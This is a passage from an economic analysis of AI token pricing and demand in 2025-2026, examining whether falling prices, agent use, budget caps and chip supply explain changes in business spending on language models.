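The figures of 3.4 and 2.2 can't be read as the effect of price, because OpenRouter gained many customers over the period and the models on sale became far more capable. Growing use of agents also raises the number of tokens and lowers the average price, even if no seller changes its price list. An agent rereads the same instructions and files at every step, and sellers charge very little for these repeated tokens because their chips can reuse earlier work.

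The two OpenRouter periods show that most of the price fall came in 2026. In 2025, tokens must have grown at least sevenfold while the average price hardly fell. Demirer and colleagues also found that customers paid steady prices that year, about $1 per million input tokens and $2 to $4 per million output tokens. Yet the price of a model as good as GPT-4 had fallen about a thousandfold in two years. Customers had used the savings to buy better models, and the model used for a typical token rose from 0.30 to 0.44 on a common index of model quality during 2025. The sales records are consistent with customers responding either to the falling price of quality or to new abilities.

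### Spending doubled while prices stood still

Early 2026 offers a cleaner comparison because prices nearly stopped falling. Divergent Compute's *Jevons or DWDM?* (2026), a newsletter from around the middle of the year, estimates that the effective token price had fallen only about 6% since January. In Ramp's data, the average price businesses paid peaked at $1.15 per million tokens in March. Tunguz's *There's not enough AI* reports that list prices of the best models rose. Anthropic charged $50 per million output tokens for Fable 5, twice the price of its Opus 5, and the price of Google's flagship rose from $1.50 to $12 over four generations.

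Fortune (2026) reported in June that spending on language models had doubled since late 2025, according to an index from the data firm Silicon Data, although token prices had fallen more than 90% since 2023. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, called this "Jevons paradox in action". But prices had mostly fallen before spending doubled, and the 6% fall in 2026 could have caused the doubling only with an implausible elasticity of about 12. Slok may still be partly right, because businesses can take a year or more to react to a price cut. The more direct explanation is that agents had become good enough to do paid work, above all in software, and that they use many tokens.

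### The price of a finished task

The cost of a task depends on the price of a token and the number of tokens used, and the number has changed even more than the price. In August 2025, Mint's *Cutting-edge AI was supposed to get cheaper. It’s more expensive than ever* estimated that a simple chatbot answer took 50 to 500 tokens, complex programming 20,000 to over 100,000, and a multi-step agent task 100,000 to over a million. If a company replaces a 500-token answer with a 500,000-token agent task, it uses 1,000 times as many tokens, so even if each token costs a tenth as much, the task costs 100 times as much as the answer did.

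A newer model can also cost more for the same task. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (2026) reported that Anthropic's Fable 5.1 cost $3.69 per task on a benchmark by Artificial Analysis, while its predecessor cost $3.14. The newer model was 18% more expensive because it wrote longer answers and reasoned for longer, even though Anthropic had cut one of its token prices by 75%. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues found that the cost of running the leading model also rose over a longer period. Buyers who always want the best model have therefore seen little or no fall in price, so their rising bills don't show how they would respond to one.

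Some firms had spent three times their full-year 2026 token budget by April, according to a TechCrunch report relayed by Mentat (2026). Northwood Systems' *AI Token Economics* reports that Uber used up its annual AI budget in four months and then, from June, limited each employee to $1,500 a month for each AI coding tool. Both accounts are second-hand, and a budget overrun can result from poor forecasting as well as strong demand.

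Employees who reach such a limit have a fixed budget, so their elasticity is exactly 1. If most of the heaviest users reach their limits, further price cuts will raise total usage in proportion and leave sellers' revenue unchanged.

### Spending stops growing

Businesses' spending on tokens leveled off in the late summer of 2026. On Ramp's platform, it rose 42% in July but only 1.5% over August and September, while the number of tokens kept rising. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3* attributes the slowdown mainly to lower prices for the best models, along with more efficient models at every level of quality. By September, the average price had fallen to 68 cents per million tokens, 41% below its March peak, according to Fortune (2026). Frontier models' share of usage also fell, from about 53% in early August to 45% in September. UA.News' *AI token spending rose 1.5% in August–September*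 reports that OpenAI halved the prices of two GPT-6 models in September and that companies were sending routine requests to cheaper models.

Ramp's co-chief executive, Eric Glyman, said in November that "over the last two months, Jevons paradox broke". He suggested that models had become good enough for much of the work businesses buy them for, so a more capable one adds little to, for example, an accounting task that a mid-range model already does well. He added that the change might be temporary and that new models could restart growth.

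The word "broke" describes the spending figures better than the usage figures. In October customers bought about 29% more tokens for about the same money. That implies an elasticity just above 1, which would have been unremarkable in any earlier study. The effect on computing depends on why the price fell. If sellers accepted lower profits, operations also rose by about 29%. If each token needed 21% fewer operations, because of better methods or a move to smaller models, operations rose by less than 2%. Ramp has only billing data, which don't show which of these happened.

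The result also depends on a small group of buyers, as about 1% of businesses account for 80% of spending on OpenAI and Anthropic. In October, the median firm in that group spent about $10,200 per employee, compared with $16.32 for the median firm overall. The heaviest spenders are mostly technology, finance and technical services companies backed by venture capital, and engineering teams made 72% of the purchases that Ramp could assign to a department. If these firms have bought most of the AI they can use, further growth has to come from companies that now spend very little. There is some sign of this in customer service teams' share of spending, which rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October, although part of that increase reflects the fall in engineering's spending.

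Two or three months is too short a period to establish a trend. Ramp's spending rose 8.9% between 23 September and 23 October, but only 1.65% between the calendar months of September and October. On OpenRouter, the ratio that MarketWatch calls elasticity fell from 5.5 to 1.6 in the third quarter and to 1.2 early in the fourth. OpenRouter attributed the change to buyers using tokens more efficiently and said demand remained strong.

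If agents worked without supervision at all hours, demand could keep growing regardless of how many employees a company has. Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026) describes how Ramp's economists tested this by measuring businesses' AI use at weekends. Sundays accounted for 9.8% of weekly tokens in the last quarter of 2025 but only 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, nearly the same as Sunday's share of ordinary card purchases. So most agents still seem to run when an employee starts them. This is consistent with OnlyCFO's figures, which show software agents overtaking people as the main source of OpenRouter's tokens in February 2026, because those figures also count agents that employees start.

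### Sold out or overbuilt?

All these calculations assume that customers can buy as many tokens as they want at the going price, but suppliers often say that customers can't. Tunguz quotes Nvidia's Jensen Huang saying that "cloud GPUs are sold out" and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, calling the demand already on order for 2028 "striking". Epoch AI has estimated that demand for tokens was growing much faster than supply.

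If they are right, the sales records understate demand. Suppose a provider can serve 100 units of work a day and customers want 150 at the current price. If the provider cuts its price by 20% and the true elasticity is 1, customers will want about 188 units, but the provider will still serve 100. An analyst would see a lower price with unchanged use and calculate an elasticity of zero. Estimates from a period of shortage are therefore too low. Comparisons between hosts avoid some of this problem because customers can go to a host with free capacity.

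Some of the evidence points the other way. OpenAI would have had little reason to cut Luna's list price by 80% if it had been short of capacity to run the model. Unless it was giving up profit to gain customers, it must have found a way to produce the tokens with much less hardware. According to Willison (2026), OpenAI said it had used GPT-5.6 Sol to improve how its servers share work and to reduce the time that GPUs sit idle. A shortage of chips can also coincide with a price war in tokens, because developers bid against each other for GPUs when each expects to need more, then lower their prices to compete for customers. Huang and Jassy also run companies that sell chips and cloud computing, so they benefit when customers believe that supplies are scarce.

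The developers' long-term contracts increase the risk of overbuilding. Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, cites reports that Anthropic owes at least $518 billion for infrastructure over about a decade, and must pay roughly 80% of it whether or not it uses the capacity. Its customers are much less committed, since metered usage brought in $13.1 billion of its $16.3 billion revenue in the first half of 2026 and many large customers reportedly have no long-term contract. If their spending falls short, Anthropic will still have to pay for the chips, and the obvious response would be to cut prices to keep them in use.

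Telecommunications companies went through something like this around 2000. Internet traffic grew 127% a year from 1997 to 2003, about 137-fold in total, yet investors in network companies such as WorldCom and Global Crossing lost nearly everything, according to Blockworks' *What crypto investors can learn from Jevons paradox*. Costs fell and usage soared, but by Divergent Compute's account the industry's efficiency rose faster than its income. A glut of AI chips could have a similar effect. Most of the cost of running an accelerator is the purchase price, which the owner has already paid, so it makes sense to keep selling tokens at any price that covers electricity and staff. Revenue and new chip orders would fall, but the number of operations, and probably the electricity they use, would keep rising until the existing chips were fully used.
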